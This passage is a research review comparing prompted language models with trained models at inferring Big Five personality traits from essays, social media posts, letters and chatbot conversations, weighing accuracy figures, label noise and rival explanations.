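Amin and colleagues write that ChatGPT did worse than all three trained models on every trait. In their figures, however, ChatGPT beat the word-count model on conscientiousness and tied with it on extraversion.

The accuracies also overstate how well the trained models did. On openness and agreeableness, RoBERTa and Word2Vec did no better than a rule that gives everyone the more common label. The last row corrects for this by averaging recall on the high and low classes, so that giving everyone the same label or guessing at random scores 50%. On this measure, ChatGPT trailed the word counts by 3.5 points instead of 7, and trailed RoBERTa by 5.5 instead of 15.

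Any conclusion about depth is weaker because the labels record strangers' first impressions, which were based on the speaker's face and voice as well as the words. If a shy person came across as outgoing on camera, a model that correctly inferred shyness from the transcript would be marked wrong. A trained model can learn what kinds of talk go with a good impression, whereas ChatGPT was only told to guess the speaker's personality from a few dozen words.

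A follow-up study, *A Wide Evaluation of ChatGPT on Affective Computing Tasks* (Amin, Mao and colleagues, 2023), ruled out one possible explanation for ChatGPT's poor results, that it drew the line between high and low in the wrong place. The study showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two transcripts at a time and asked which expressed more of a trait. It used the March 2023 versions of both models and about 8,000 pairs drawn from 1,996 transcripts. For comparison, it trained two neural networks that process text in order, one that took RoBERTa's vectors as input and one that learned everything from the training transcripts.

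| Predictor | Pairs in the right order, average of five traits | Corresponding correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Network with RoBERTa vectors | 59.8% | .30 |
| Network trained from scratch | 57.6% | .24 |
| GPT-4 | 54.4% | .14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.0% | .06 |

The correlations come from the arcsine formula and are approximate. GPT-4 did worse than the network with RoBERTa vectors on all five traits, and worse than the network trained from scratch on all but conscientiousness. On neuroticism it was right 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. A bias toward calling everyone open or agreeable can't explain these results, because the models chose between two people.

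Amin and colleagues found ChatGPT weak on tasks with implicit signals, among which they count predicting personality, detecting sarcasm and predicting how often people would share a tweet. This is close to a finding that it lacked depth, since a model with a good picture of the speaker should be good at picking up what the words only imply. The sarcasm results suggest another explanation. The network with RoBERTa vectors reached 91% and GPT-4 67%, but the test headlines all came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, or *HuffPost*. A model trained on nearly 19,000 labelled headlines may recognise each publication's style rather than detect sarcasm. Some of the trained models' lead on personality may likewise come from learning how the observers rated people.

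### Essays and tweets

In *Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?*, Ji, Wu and colleagues tested the version of GPT-3.5 available to programmers in 2023 on about 250 of the student essays and about 30 of the Twitter users in PAN 2015. They also trained models on 80% of each dataset. These included a recurrent neural network (RNN), which processes a text word by word, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and none relied on word counts. For HPMN (BERT), a 2022 system that adds information from lists of personality-related words to BERT, they quoted published results rather than running it themselves.

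Ji and colleagues tried several prompts with GPT-3.5. One used the chain-of-thought instruction "Let's think step by step". Another included one labelled example, so it was not zero-shot. Three more combined the step-by-step instruction with a request to analyse the text at the level of words, sentences or the whole document. If GPT-3.5 refused to answer, they filled in the more common label.

| Predictor | Essays, average accuracy | PAN 2015, average accuracy |
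|---|---|---|
| RNN | 50.3% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 57.3% | 55.3% |
| HPMN (BERT), quoted | 80.9% | 67.5% |
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | 57.4% | 57.3% |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 57.8% | 60.7% |
| GPT-3.5, one example | 58.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-3.5, step by step, sentence level | 57.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5, step by step, document level | 58.3% | 59.3% |

GPT-3.5 matched the fine-tuned RoBERTa on the essays and did slightly better on the PAN tweets. It also had more text to work with, because Ji and colleagues cut every text to 512 words for the RNN and RoBERTa, while the essays average 749 words and each Twitter user's text averages 1,405. The PAN results are very uncertain, because with only 30 people, one more correct answer raises the accuracy on a trait by 3.3 percentage points.

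The step-by-step prompt provides the table's most direct evidence about depth. In one answer, GPT-3.5 rated a student high in conscientiousness because the student felt pressure to do well and wanted to please their parents, which looks like a judgement about a person. If such reasoning used an understanding of the author that the plain prompt left unused, it should improve accuracy, but on the essays it raised the average by only 0.4 points, about one more correct answer per trait.

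Ji and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the author's actual gender or age, using the whole PAN dataset. Average accuracy fell from 55.5% to 55.2% with gender and to 54.0% with age, although correct information should improve a good picture of the author, or at least not worsen it. The share of women GPT-3.5 rated high in openness rose from 75% to 82% when it was given their gender, while the true share was 51%. The changes in accuracy are small enough to be chance, but the growing error for women suggests that GPT-3.5 was applying a generalisation about a group rather than refining its assessment of each person.

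### The doubtful 80%

*Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?* reports in its abstract that GPT-3.5 trails the best trained system. On the essays, this gap depends entirely on HPMN's quoted average of 80.9%, which Di Cursi and colleagues consider inflated. They say trained systems usually score 55% to 65% on the essays, take about 60% as representative, and note that HPMN's developers reported accuracy without separate results for the high and low classes.

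The complaint about missing class results is fair, but their absence can't explain the accuracy figure. Di Cursi and colleagues describe a model that correctly identifies 400 of 500 people who are high on a trait and 200 of 500 who are low. They say its accuracy is 80%, but it is right about 600 people out of 1,000, which is 60%. When two classes are equally large, accuracy is the average of the two recalls, so a model with 80% accuracy must have a recall of at least 60% on its weaker class. A model could not reach such a score on the essays by always favouring one class, because the classes there are nearly equal.

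The better reason for doubt is that other trained systems scored far lower. Ji and colleagues' own RoBERTa reached 57.3%, and Mairesse and colleagues' word-based system of 2007 averaged 57%. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024), which presents a dataset for giving language models different personalities, also reports scores between 50% and 60% for RoBERTa on the essays. It concludes that the essays were not well suited to training such a classifier.

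The arcsine formula gives another reason to doubt HPMN's reported accuracy of 80.9%. For scores split at the median, that accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about .83 between the predictions and the questionnaire, whereas the correlation is usually around .70 when the same people answer a personality questionnaire twice. HPMN would have to predict a student's answers from one essay better than the student's own earlier answers could. The formula is only approximate here, but even a somewhat lower correlation would be remarkable. Di Cursi and colleagues do not identify a mistake in the original experiment, so the cause of the high accuracy is unknown.

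The size of the gap on the essays depends almost entirely on which trained score one accepts. GPT-3.5's best average was 58.3%.

| Trained system | Accuracy on the essays | Lead over GPT-3.5's best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| HPMN (BERT) | 80.9% | 22.6 points |
| Representative score, according to Di Cursi and colleagues | About 60% | About 2 points |
| Ji and colleagues' RoBERTa | 57.3% | −1.0 points |
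| Mairesse and colleagues' word-based system | 57% | −1 point |

With about 250 test essays, a difference of 1 or 2 points could easily be due to chance, and the systems were not all tested on the same essays. If HPMN is excluded, GPT-3.5 was about as accurate as the trained systems. This is still consistent with the view that prompted models show no added depth, which requires only that they do no better, but there is no longer a large deficit to support it. Anyone who holds this view also has to explain how a model given no labelled essays matched systems trained on about 2,000.

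### Five models, three datasets

Di Cursi and colleagues published their own experiments in November 2025, but they used older or smaller models. These were GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights (Phi-3, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral). They tested the models on the student essays, the public myPersonality sample and PANDORA. They tested each open model with a simple prompt and again with a complex one, which added a description of the trait, typical behaviours and lists of adjectives. They tested GPT-4 with only a simple prompt. Counting each of the five traits separately, they ran 135 experiments.

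The researchers trained no models of their own, so the comparison is with earlier published results of around 60%. No prompted model did better than the strongest earlier systems. The best balanced result was Mistral's for agreeableness on myPersonality, using the complex prompt. Its accuracy was 60.8%, with an F1 of about .6 for both classes, which is roughly level with the earlier results. Luck probably helped, since this was the best of 135 experiments and was based on 250 people.

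The F1 reached .5 for both classes in only 13 of the 135 experiments. Random guessing would come close to that on the essays, so most of the models must have leaned heavily toward one answer. With one of its prompts, for example, Llama 3.1 recognised only 18% of the myPersonality users who were not high in openness. Its accuracy was still 63.2%, higher than Mistral's, because 70.4% of the users were high in openness. The complex prompt did not correct this tendency. It usually made the models more likely to call a trait present, which helped only if they had been calling it absent too often.

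With the simple prompt, Phi-3 gave no valid answer for more than 80% of the essays on most traits, sometimes because it misinterpreted the task and sometimes because it returned a message that it lacked context. The complex prompt eliminated these failures. Di Cursi and colleagues excluded invalid answers when they calculated accuracy, so Phi-3's scores with the simple prompt are based on a small and possibly unusual selection of essays.

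The instructions also make these results poor evidence about depth. GPT-4's prompt told it to answer 1 for a high or moderate level of the trait, but PANDORA counted a trait as present only if the writer's score was high. GPT-4 could be marked wrong for correctly judging a writer to be moderately extraverted. The simple prompt for the open models asked about the text rather than its author. A model that recognised an anxious author behind a cheerful comment should still have answered that neuroticism was absent.

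## The view that accuracy without training is a sign of a rich model of people

Park and colleagues trained their word-based model on the questionnaire scores of 66,732 people, whereas a researcher who prompts GPT-4 gives it no such scores. To rate a stranger's conscientiousness from Facebook posts, GPT-4 has to rely on what it learned in general training about conscientious people and how they write. If its ratings are nearly as accurate as the trained model's, it presumably learned from general text much of what the trained model learned from the questionnaire scores.

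On this view, a prompted model's accuracy can be a sign of a rich model of people even if it doesn't beat a trained model's. The strength of the argument depends on how close the two accuracies are and on whether something simpler than a model of people could explain them.

### Why predicting words might require a model of the writer

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in very large collections of text, and it helps to know who is writing. Suppose that half of all writers are anxious. After the words "I'm so", anxious writers continue with "worried" 10% of the time, and other writers 2% of the time. Without any information about the writer, the best estimate for "worried" is 6%. But if the earlier text is four times as likely to come from an anxious writer, the chance that the writer is anxious rises from 50% to 80%. The best estimate for "worried" then rises to 0.8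 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. In general,

p(next word | text) = Σ p(next word | text, type of writer) × p(type of writer | text),

with the sum running over all types of writer.

Training favors the better estimate because the model's penalty at each word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. In the example, estimating 8.4% instead of 6% lowers the average penalty by about 0.007 bits. This reduction is very small, but similar ones are possible throughout the training text.

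The AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Someone who multiplies two large primes can easily write down the product followed by the primes, but a model predicting the primes from the product would have to factor it, which is far harder. Similarly, predicting which mistake a writer will make requires a good model of the writer, even though the writer makes it without trying. In his most extreme example, someone makes up a string of nonsense words ending in "mongo". A powerful mind that had read this person's entire social media history might give "mongo" a 20% chance in advance. Yudkowsky thinks that most of the work would be "figuring out exactly who's talking". He adds that GPT models are not this capable.

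Yudkowsky argued that human ability does not limit what a model can learn from human text. He did not discuss personality tests, but if training rewards working out who is writing, it should also reward learning about the traits that affect how people write.

One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on the forum LessWrong objected that Yudkowsky defends a claim about the training task but concludes with a claim about what the trained models are. Knowledge of the writer can help with the task even if a particular model never acquires it. Another reader pointed out that how hard a task is depends on how well it must be done. Predicting text almost perfectly might take superhuman insight into people, but predicting it as well as GPT-4 does might take much less. A third noted that developers now also train models on human feedback and synthetic data, so next-word prediction explains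 only part of what the models can do.

A language model can also predict text well without representing its author. A comment on *GPTs are predictors not imitators* quotes the pseudonymous writer janus, who describes the goal of this kind of training as "Bayes-optimal conditional inference". The formula above is an example of such inference, but it specifies only the best probabilities, which a model can approach in different ways. The model might estimate how anxious the writer is and use that estimate to predict every later word. Or it might learn separately that "nervous" makes "worried" more likely, that "sleepless" does too, and so on for thousands of word pairs, without representing the writer at all.

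A language model probably gains much less from working out a writer's personality than from working out other facts, such as the writer's language, topic or age. If a trait barely changes which words people use, knowing it barely helps to predict those words. Park and colleagues had about 4,100 words from the average user and still reached a correlation of only .38. The argument makes it plausible that language models learn something about personality, but tests are needed to show how much.

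### How close the accuracies are

Much of this view comes from a study by Peters and Matz, who published the final version in June 2024. Its 1,000 users were 24 years old on average, and 63% were women. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated each user's 200 statuses three times, in ten chunks each time. The three rounds of ratings correlated with each other at .73 to .96, which means that randomness in the models' answers caused little of their error.

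Two later studies used newer models. Marengo and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024, on two years of posts by 1,214 Italian Facebook users. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on 2,347 of the student essays and on tweets by the 294 Twitter users in PAN 2015. Most of these users had 100 tweets each in the dataset. Piastra and Catellani told the model to act as a social psychologist and rate each trait from −0.5 to +0.5, then averaged the ratings from four runs.

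The table gives correlations with self-reports. The first column of results is for Park and colleagues' trained model.

| Trait | Trained model, Facebook | GPT-3.5, Facebook | GPT-4, Facebook | GPT-4o and Gemini averaged, Italian Facebook | GPT-4o, essays | GPT-4o, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .43 | .28 | .33 | .31 | .27 | −.04 |
| Conscientiousness | .37 | .22 | .26 | .23 | .26 | .20 |
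| Extraversion | .42 | .29 | .32 | .27 | .28 | .13 |
| Agreeableness | .35 | .30 | .32 | .24 | .24 | .09 |
| Neuroticism | .35 | .26 | .29 | .18 | .28 | .26 |
| Average | .38 | .27 | .31 | .25 | .27 | .13 |

Peters and Matz call the prompted models' accuracy "similar" to that of trained models in the abstract, and "slightly lower" in the discussion than the average of .37 they cite for Park and colleagues. The abstract of their first version, from September 2023, gave the average correlation of .29 without comparing it to trained models.

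The gap is larger when the questionnaires are equally long. Park and colleagues' model averaged .41 among users who had answered 100 questions, as all of Peters and Matz's users had. GPT-4's average was .10 lower. This difference is substantial in variance explained (10% for GPT-4 and 17% for Park and colleagues' model), though it may look small in the number of pairs of people ranked correctly (about 60 in 100 and 63 in 100). Park and colleagues' users had written slightly more, but this can explain only a small part of the gap.

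Even so, a correlation of .31 without any labelled examples needs an explanation. A wider gap between the prompted and trained models would weaken but not eliminate the case that the prompted model has a rich model of people, since general training would then replace less of what labels provide.

Peters and Matz also varied the amount of text. More statuses generally gave higher correlations, but most of the correlations were close to their maximum well before 200 statuses, and for conscientiousness the gains ended especially early. This is what one would expect from averaging. If the ratings from a single chunk correlate with the trait at r₁, and the ratings from any two chunks correlate with each other at ρ, then the average over n chunks correlates with the trait at

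rₙ = r₁ × √n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = .5, averaging ratings over four chunks multiplies the correlation by 1.26 and averaging over ten multiplies it by 1.35. The multiplier can't exceed 1.41, however many chunks are used. Averaging reduces errors that vary from chunk to chunk but not those that recur in every chunk. For example, if a model gives lower conscientiousness ratings to text with swearing, someone who always swears will get a low rating each time.

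Splitting the text into chunks also limited what the test could show about how rich GPT-4's model of a person is. GPT-4 received about 340 words at a time, so it could not connect remarks in different chunks. Peters and Matz expect that models that can process longer texts at once might be more accurate.

The Italian correlations are only slightly lower than GPT-4's, but they are the best that Marengo and Settanni obtained, after averaging across both models and both years. According to the discussion in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, they are also corrected for measurement error in the self-reports, unlike the other correlations in the table. The questionnaire had only two items per trait, so the correction may have raised the correlations a lot. If the questionnaire's reliability were .70, for instance, the uncorrected average would be about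 .21. The short questionnaire probably accounts for some of the shortfall, so the result does not show that GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4.

On the essays, prompting does seem to be as accurate as training. Under the same assumptions as before, GPT-4o's average correlation of .27 corresponds to classifying about 59% of people correctly as high or low, which is about as accurate as trained systems usually are. However, researchers have long used these essays, so OpenAI's training data may have included some of them together with their writers' scores.

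Piastra and Catellani compared GPT-4o only with published averages for trained methods. They cite one meta-analysis of 23 studies, with correlations of .26 to .30, and another of 26 studies, with correlations of .29 to .40. GPT-4o's results on the essays are near the bottom of the first range and below the second. Piastra and Catellani conclude that its ability is remarkable given that nobody trained it for the task.

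The tweets gave much worse results. With 294 people, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about ±.11, so GPT-4o's ratings of openness and agreeableness were not detectably better than chance. The labels came from a questionnaire with two items per trait, which would lower any predictor's score. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because neuroticism was also measured with two items and had a correlation of .26.

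### Diaries and streams of thought

The strongest recent claim for prompted models comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, March 2026). Seven commercial language models scored the Big Five from texts from two samples. People in one sample expressed whatever was on their minds, and people in the other kept daily video diaries.

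Wright and colleagues report that the scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as several established benchmarks, including other people's ratings, repeated short surveys during daily life, and purpose-built machine learning models. The average of the seven models' scores agreed best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes.

*Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan news release about the study, reports that there were more than 160 participants and that the researchers asked each language model to answer personality questions as the participant would. Older text-analysis methods did much worse, according to the release. It opens by claiming that AI can predict someone's personality as well as or better than the people closest to them, but later states that the study did not test AI against the judgments of friends or family.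 That comparison must have come from other research.

The benchmark for trained models probably also came from published accuracy figures, since Wright and colleagues list "bespoke machine learning models" among their established benchmarks. They had too few people to train a model like Park and colleagues', though they could have applied an existing one. The result therefore does not show that prompted models would beat a good trained model on the same recordings. The sample is also small. Even if all 160 people had been in one group, a correlation of .40 would have had a margin of error of about ±.13.

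Averaging the scores of seven models is a further advantage over using a single trained model. The formula for chunks also applies to models. If each of seven models correlated with self-reports at .35, and their scores correlated with each other at .70, their average would correlate with self-reports at about .41. These figures are invented, but they show that averaging alone could account for a difference as large as many in this field.

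The texts may also have been easier to judge than Facebook statuses. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, a July 2026 study that applied the same zero-shot approach to diaries, shows why. The researchers asked people to spend a minute describing the day's most significant event, including "how you behaved, and how you felt", and the answers averaged 120 words. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, rated these texts for daily signs of psychological problems, such as negative emotions and antagonism. The ratings correlated with self-reports at .42 on average, and the benchmarks again came from published meta-analyses. Someone who describes feeling worried and snapping at a colleague has already answered part of the questionnaire. To rate this person accurately, a model has to understand the answer, which takes more than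 counting words but may take little insight into character.

*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports the opposite pattern for another kind of text written for assessment. It compared several methods on a large sample of answers to open-ended questions. Predictions agreed more closely with self-reports when the models were more customised and more sophisticated, and zero-shot language models did worst. Because the methods were compared on the same set of answers, this is better evidence about the value of training than a comparison with published benchmarks. Prompted models therefore do not always have the advantage when people are asked to describe themselves.

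The link between Wright and colleagues' scores and mental health could be better evidence of a rich model than a match with a personality questionnaire, because a rich model of a person should help predict several things about them. But if someone mentions therapy in a diary, it is easy to predict that they have sought treatment even without a rich model. To test for a rich model, researchers would have to check whether the scores predict outcomes that the person never mentioned.

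### What kind of impression the models form

Peters and Matz argue that ChatGPT can turn accounts of daily activities into "a holistic picture" of someone's dispositions. In their significance statement, they suggest that language models are developing "nuanced representations of human psychology". Their direct evidence is the accuracy of the ratings, but they also compared the models with human observers.

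For 68 users, Peters and Matz had ratings by Facebook friends on a ten-item questionnaire. The friends' ratings correlated with self-reports at .30 on average, and the models' ratings correlated with the friends' at .27 for GPT-3.5 and .28 for GPT-4. Peters and Matz conclude that ChatGPT is about as accurate as human observers and seems to use similar cues. Matching friends would be impressive, because friends know far more about a person than what appears on Facebook. But with 68 people, a correlation of .30 has a margin of error of about ±.22, so the true accuracies could differ considerably.

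The suggestion that the models use the same cues as humans is also uncertain. On conscientiousness, the models agreed more closely with the friends than either did with the users. The models may have used the same cues as the friends, or they may have learned the same stereotypes about what a conscientious person posts. Elsewhere in the paper, Peters and Matz acknowledge that they cannot say whether the cues are the same, and that how the models reach their judgments is unknown.

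Different language models agree closely with each other. In Marengo and Settanni's study, the correlation between GPT-4o's and Gemini's ratings, averaged over the two years, ranged from .58 for neuroticism to .83 for extraversion. If the two sets of extraversion ratings had only the questionnaire trait in common, and each correlated with it at .27, they would correlate with each other at only about .07 (.27 × .27). The models must therefore respond to many of the same features of the posts, most of which have little to do with the questionnaire score.

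Those features also last, since the models' combined ratings from different years correlated at .44 for conscientiousness and up to .60 for openness. Ratings can be stable without any picture of the author, as Park and colleagues' word-based predictions were also far more stable than they were accurate. Stability therefore doesn't establish that the models recognise a lasting public persona that ten questions fail to measure, as a supporter of the rich-model view could say.

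Differences between men and women give mixed evidence for this view. In Peters and Matz's data, women rated themselves about 0.15 standard deviations higher than men on agreeableness, judging by the published test statistics, while both models rated women about 0.9 higher. On neuroticism, women rated themselves about 0.4 standard deviations higher, but the models' ratings of men and women did not differ significantly. One possible cause is that women used a warmer tone in their posts, which led the models to rate them as more agreeable and emotionally stable. The correlations with self-reports barely changed when Peters and Matz removed the average difference between men and women from the ratings, so the models were not just guessing users' gender and rating them accordingly.

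The models did better on age differences. Peters and Matz divided users at the median age without telling the models how old anyone was. The older half rated themselves about 0.5 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.2 lower on neuroticism. GPT-4's ratings differed in the same directions, by about 0.7 and 0.3. It could have produced these differences by inferring what older users' lives were like, but also by associating words about work with high conscientiousness and words about homework with low conscientiousness. GPT-3.5 rated older users lower on openness, although they had rated themselves higher. It also made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness, but smaller ones on agreeableness. GPT-4's errors did not differ between the age groups, so only GPT-3.5's results support the abstract's claim that the models are more accurate for younger people.

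GPT-4o failed more clearly to take the writer's situation into account when it rated the essays. On the scale from −0.5 to +0.5, the students rated their own neuroticism at −0.01 on average, while Piastra and Catellani found that GPT-4o rated it at 0.38, nearly two standard deviations higher. The students had spent 20 minutes writing down their thoughts as they came, and even calm people may dwell on worries when they do this. A reader who understood the exercise would allow for that.

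GPT-4o also estimated its own accuracy poorly. Piastra and Catellani asked it to give each rating a confidence from 0 to 1. On the tweets, its average confidence was about 0.8 for both extraversion and openness, although the corresponding correlations were only about .10 and −.03 with that prompt. When they gave it fewer tweets, the correlations fell toward zero but its confidence stayed fairly high. On the essays, its most confident ratings were, if anything, less accurate. This is evidence against the idea that GPT-4o builds a picture of an author and can tell which parts are missing. It does not rule out such a picture, since judging people and reporting confidence accurately may be separate abilities.

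### Word associations as a rival explanation

The argument from accuracy depends on the prompted model having learned nothing from labelled authors, but it may have learned from them indirectly. Schwartz and colleagues published lists of the words associated with each trait among some 75,000 myPersonality users, and Park and colleagues published similar findings. A language model trained on these papers, or on news reports about them, could use the published associations to rate an author without any picture of that author as an individual. The associations would work especially well in Peters and Matz's test, because its users also came from myPersonality. If GPT-4 rated users this way, its ratings would roughly reproduce the trained model's.

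Weak links would be enough. The formula for averaging chunks also applies to cues within a text. Suppose that a model knows 50 cues for extraversion, each of which correlates with the trait at only .08, and that the cues correlate with each other at .05. If it simply adds them up with equal weights, the total correlates with the trait at

.08 × √50 / √(1 + 49 × .05) ≈ .30,

which is about what GPT-4 achieved. The model would need to know which direction each cue points in, but not how much weight to give it. The figures are again invented, but correlations of this size are realistic for language and personality.

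Results from different prompts are consistent with this account. GPT-3 came "somewhat close" to the trained model only when V Ganesan and colleagues added knowledge about the trait to the prompt. Piastra and Catellani gave GPT-4o similar help, including questionnaire items and a list of 100 adjectives, and found little or no improvement. GPT-4o may already have known this information, which would fit the idea that it had learned the published links, but a model with a rich understanding of people wouldn't need the help either.

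Memorised word lists probably don't fully explain the accuracy of prompted models. Arnoux and colleagues' word-and-phrase model did poorly on short texts, which contain few listed words, but Peters and Matz's models were already fairly accurate with 20 statuses. Marengo and Settanni's models also worked on Italian posts, although the best-known lists are in English. A prompted model must at least be able to extend a link between "party" and a trait to other words for parties, including words in other languages.

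That ability falls well short of a model of the author. Ordinary writing often connects behaviour with character, as when a novelist describes an outgoing guest at a party or someone on a forum explains that introverts need time alone. A language model could learn thousands of these connections without reading any academic papers and apply them one at a time. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (2026) describes research in which GPT-4 predicted the overall pattern of people's answers before any of them had responded. GPT-4 could not have used information about them, so general knowledge of how people talk about personality must have been enough.

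*Large language models as psychometric laboratories* (2026) offers some evidence that such connections do not form a coherent person. The researchers had a language model answer a short Italian personality questionnaire as simulated people, and compared the results with students' answers. The individual answers were plausible, but the relations between traits did not match those in the human data. The researchers suggest that the model generates each answer from learned associations and cues in the prompt, with no personal history to make the answers consistent. They tested only one family of models and one questionnaire. Inventing a person is also a different task from judging one. An author's own words can supply the consistency that an invented character lacks, so a model might fail this test and still form a coherent picture of someone whose writing it is given.

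## The view that the text and the questionnaires limit every method

If a text contains little about its author's traits and the questionnaire measures them poorly, every predictor will score low. A model with a detailed understanding of people and one that only counts words would then get similar results. On this view, near-equal accuracy is no evidence either way about whether a prompted model has such an understanding.

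The view rests on the idea of an accuracy ceiling. Imagine finding everyone who might have written exactly the same text and averaging their questionnaire scores. No predictor that has only the text can do better than to give this average. The ceiling is therefore

r_max = √(variance of these averages / variance of all scores).

Nobody can directly calculate the highest correlation that a set of texts and labels allows, because each text has only one author. But if any method reaches a certain correlation on new people, this ceiling must be at least about that high. Low scores from several methods are weaker evidence of a low ceiling, because all of them may miss useful information in the texts.

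### Noise in the labels

A questionnaire score mixes a lasting level of the trait with accidents, such as the person's mood that day or an odd reading of one item. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Random accidents do not change how two measures vary together, but they increase the spread of each, so the correlation shrinks:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of predictions × reliability of labels).

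If both reliabilities are .70, a true correlation of .50 appears as .35, and even a perfect one appears as only .70.

Label noise affects all methods alike, but the reliability of the predictions depends partly on the method. Reliability here is how well predictions from one sample of a person's writing match those from another, and it was about .70 for Park and colleagues' word-based model. Having a language model rate the same text twice measures only the randomness in its answers, not how much they would change with a different sample of the person's writing.

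Short questionnaires are noisier because the accidents have fewer answers over which to cancel out. If any two items correlate with each other at c, the average of k items has a reliability of

kc / (1 + (k − 1)c).

The BFI-10 has two items per trait, and the 60-item BFI-2 has twelve. If c = .30, two items give a reliability of .46 and twelve give .84. A predictor with a true correlation of .50 and no noise of its own would correlate at .34 with the two-item score and .46 with the twelve-item score.

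Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, estimated the reliability of the BFI-10 among their 518 interviewees from how well its items agreed. Reliability ranged from .43 for openness to .69 for conscientiousness, which would limit a method's correlation with the questionnaire scores to about .65 for openness and .83 for conscientiousness. The true limits may be higher, because two items that cover different sides of a trait can agree poorly even when people answer both consistently. Label noise of this size removes at most about a third of a correlation, so it can't reduce a strong correlation to near zero. Where correlations are that low, either the text lacks the information or the predictors fail to use it.

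### Traits that the text does not show

Comparing ratings by strangers who read a text with ratings by someone who knows its author helps to distinguish errors caused by noisy labels from errors caused by uninformative text. In *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?*, 155 Czechs answered a 44-item questionnaire about themselves and wrote four letters of 180 to 200 words each: a job application, an invitation from a holiday, a complaint about problems at home, and an apology to someone they had let down. A person close to each writer answered the same questionnaire about the writer. Two readers without psychology degrees learned what the traits mean and rated the author of each letter. GPT-3.5 rated the letters on the same scales, using four versions of the prompt.

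The table gives rank correlations with the writers' own scores. A rank correlation shows how similarly two measures order people, regardless of how far apart their scores are.

| Trait | Partner | Reader A | Reader B | GPT-3.5, four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .42 | .03 | .03 | .06 to .09 |
| Conscientiousness | .29 | .13 | .15 | .02 to .16 |
| Extraversion | .70 | .09 | .01 | .01 to .04 |
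| Agreeableness | .20 | .10 | .02 | .09 to .10 |
| Neuroticism | .42 | .00 | .01 | −.01 to .05 |
| Average | .41 | .07 | .04 | .04 to .07 |

For extraversion, the partners' ratings correlated with the self-reports at .70, while neither the readers nor GPT-3.5 got above .09. Noisy labels cannot be the main problem for this trait, because they allow a correlation of at least .70. The case of agreeableness is less clear, since even the partners reached only .20, perhaps because people judge their own kindness differently than those close to them do.

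The comparison favors the partners a little, because they knew the writers well and used the same questionnaire as them. The readers and GPT-3.5 also judged one letter at a time, and the researchers never combined the four ratings of each writer. But averaging four ratings can at most double a correlation, and only if their errors are completely unrelated. Doubling the best average in the table, .07, would give .14, which is still far below the partners' .41.

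Human readers' accuracy is not the upper limit, however. On the complaint letters alone, GPT-3.5's ratings of agreeableness correlated with the self-reports at .21 to .28, depending on the prompt, while the two readers' ratings correlated at .04 and −.04. A complaint may be a good test of agreeableness, since the writer has to choose how harsh to be. On the holiday letters, GPT-3.5 reached .25 to .33 for conscientiousness, and one reader also reached .25. These are among the best results from 20 combinations of trait and letter, so luck probably contributed. If they are real, the highest achievable accuracy depends on the kind of text, and a model can find information that two attentive readers miss.

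*The signal is the ceiling* (2026) describes a similar limit outside personality research, in predictions of fans' survey ratings from their written comments. All capable models did well on clearly positive comments. They predicted ratings that were too low when comments mentioned practical problems, because the fans had largely discounted these problems in their ratings without saying so. Better instructions could reduce a model's bias toward negative details but could not supply a judgement missing from the text.

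Personality questionnaires pose the same difficulty. Someone who rates how well "I am generally trusting" describes them sums up years of experience, while a letter about a noisy neighbour describes one episode.

### Conversations that draw people out

If the text is the main limit, the same model should become more accurate when people disclose more. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) tested this by experiment in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*. In February 2024, 566 Americans with an average age of 38 each sent 15 messages to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. They knew they were talking to an AI but did not know the study's purpose. Afterwards they answered the 60-item BFI-2.

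The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in their instructions:

- The assessment version had to hold a natural conversation and rate the user's Big Five traits without letting the user notice.
- The acquaintance version had to get to know the user, as if at a first meeting, and get a sense of their character.
- The assistant version received only the common default instruction "You are a helpful assistant".

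The researchers told about half of the people with each version to chat as they would with someone they had just met, and let the other half use the chatbot however they liked. GPT-4 then received the transcript, including the chatbot's messages, and rated the user from 1 to 5 on each trait. The researchers repeated the rating three times and averaged the results.

The table gives correlations with the self-reports, averaged over the two groups of users.

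| Trait | Assessment | Acquaintance | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .41 | .24 | .11 |
| Conscientiousness | .35 | .15 | .03 |
| Extraversion | .54 | .19 | .09 |
| Agreeableness | .36 | .27 | .20 |
| Neuroticism | .55 | .24 | .16 |
| Average | .44 | .22 | .12 |

By the arcsine formula, GPT-4 would put about 65 in 100 pairs of people in the right order after an assessment chat, 57 after an acquaintance chat and 54 after an assistant chat. The assessment version beat the acquaintance version by too much for chance to explain. Each version had about 190 users, so the difference of .22 in average correlation has a standard error between about .04 and .09, depending on how strongly the errors on the five traits are correlated. The instructions to users made no significant difference. With the assessment version, for example, the average correlation was .44 for users told to chat naturally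 and .45 for those free to do as they liked.

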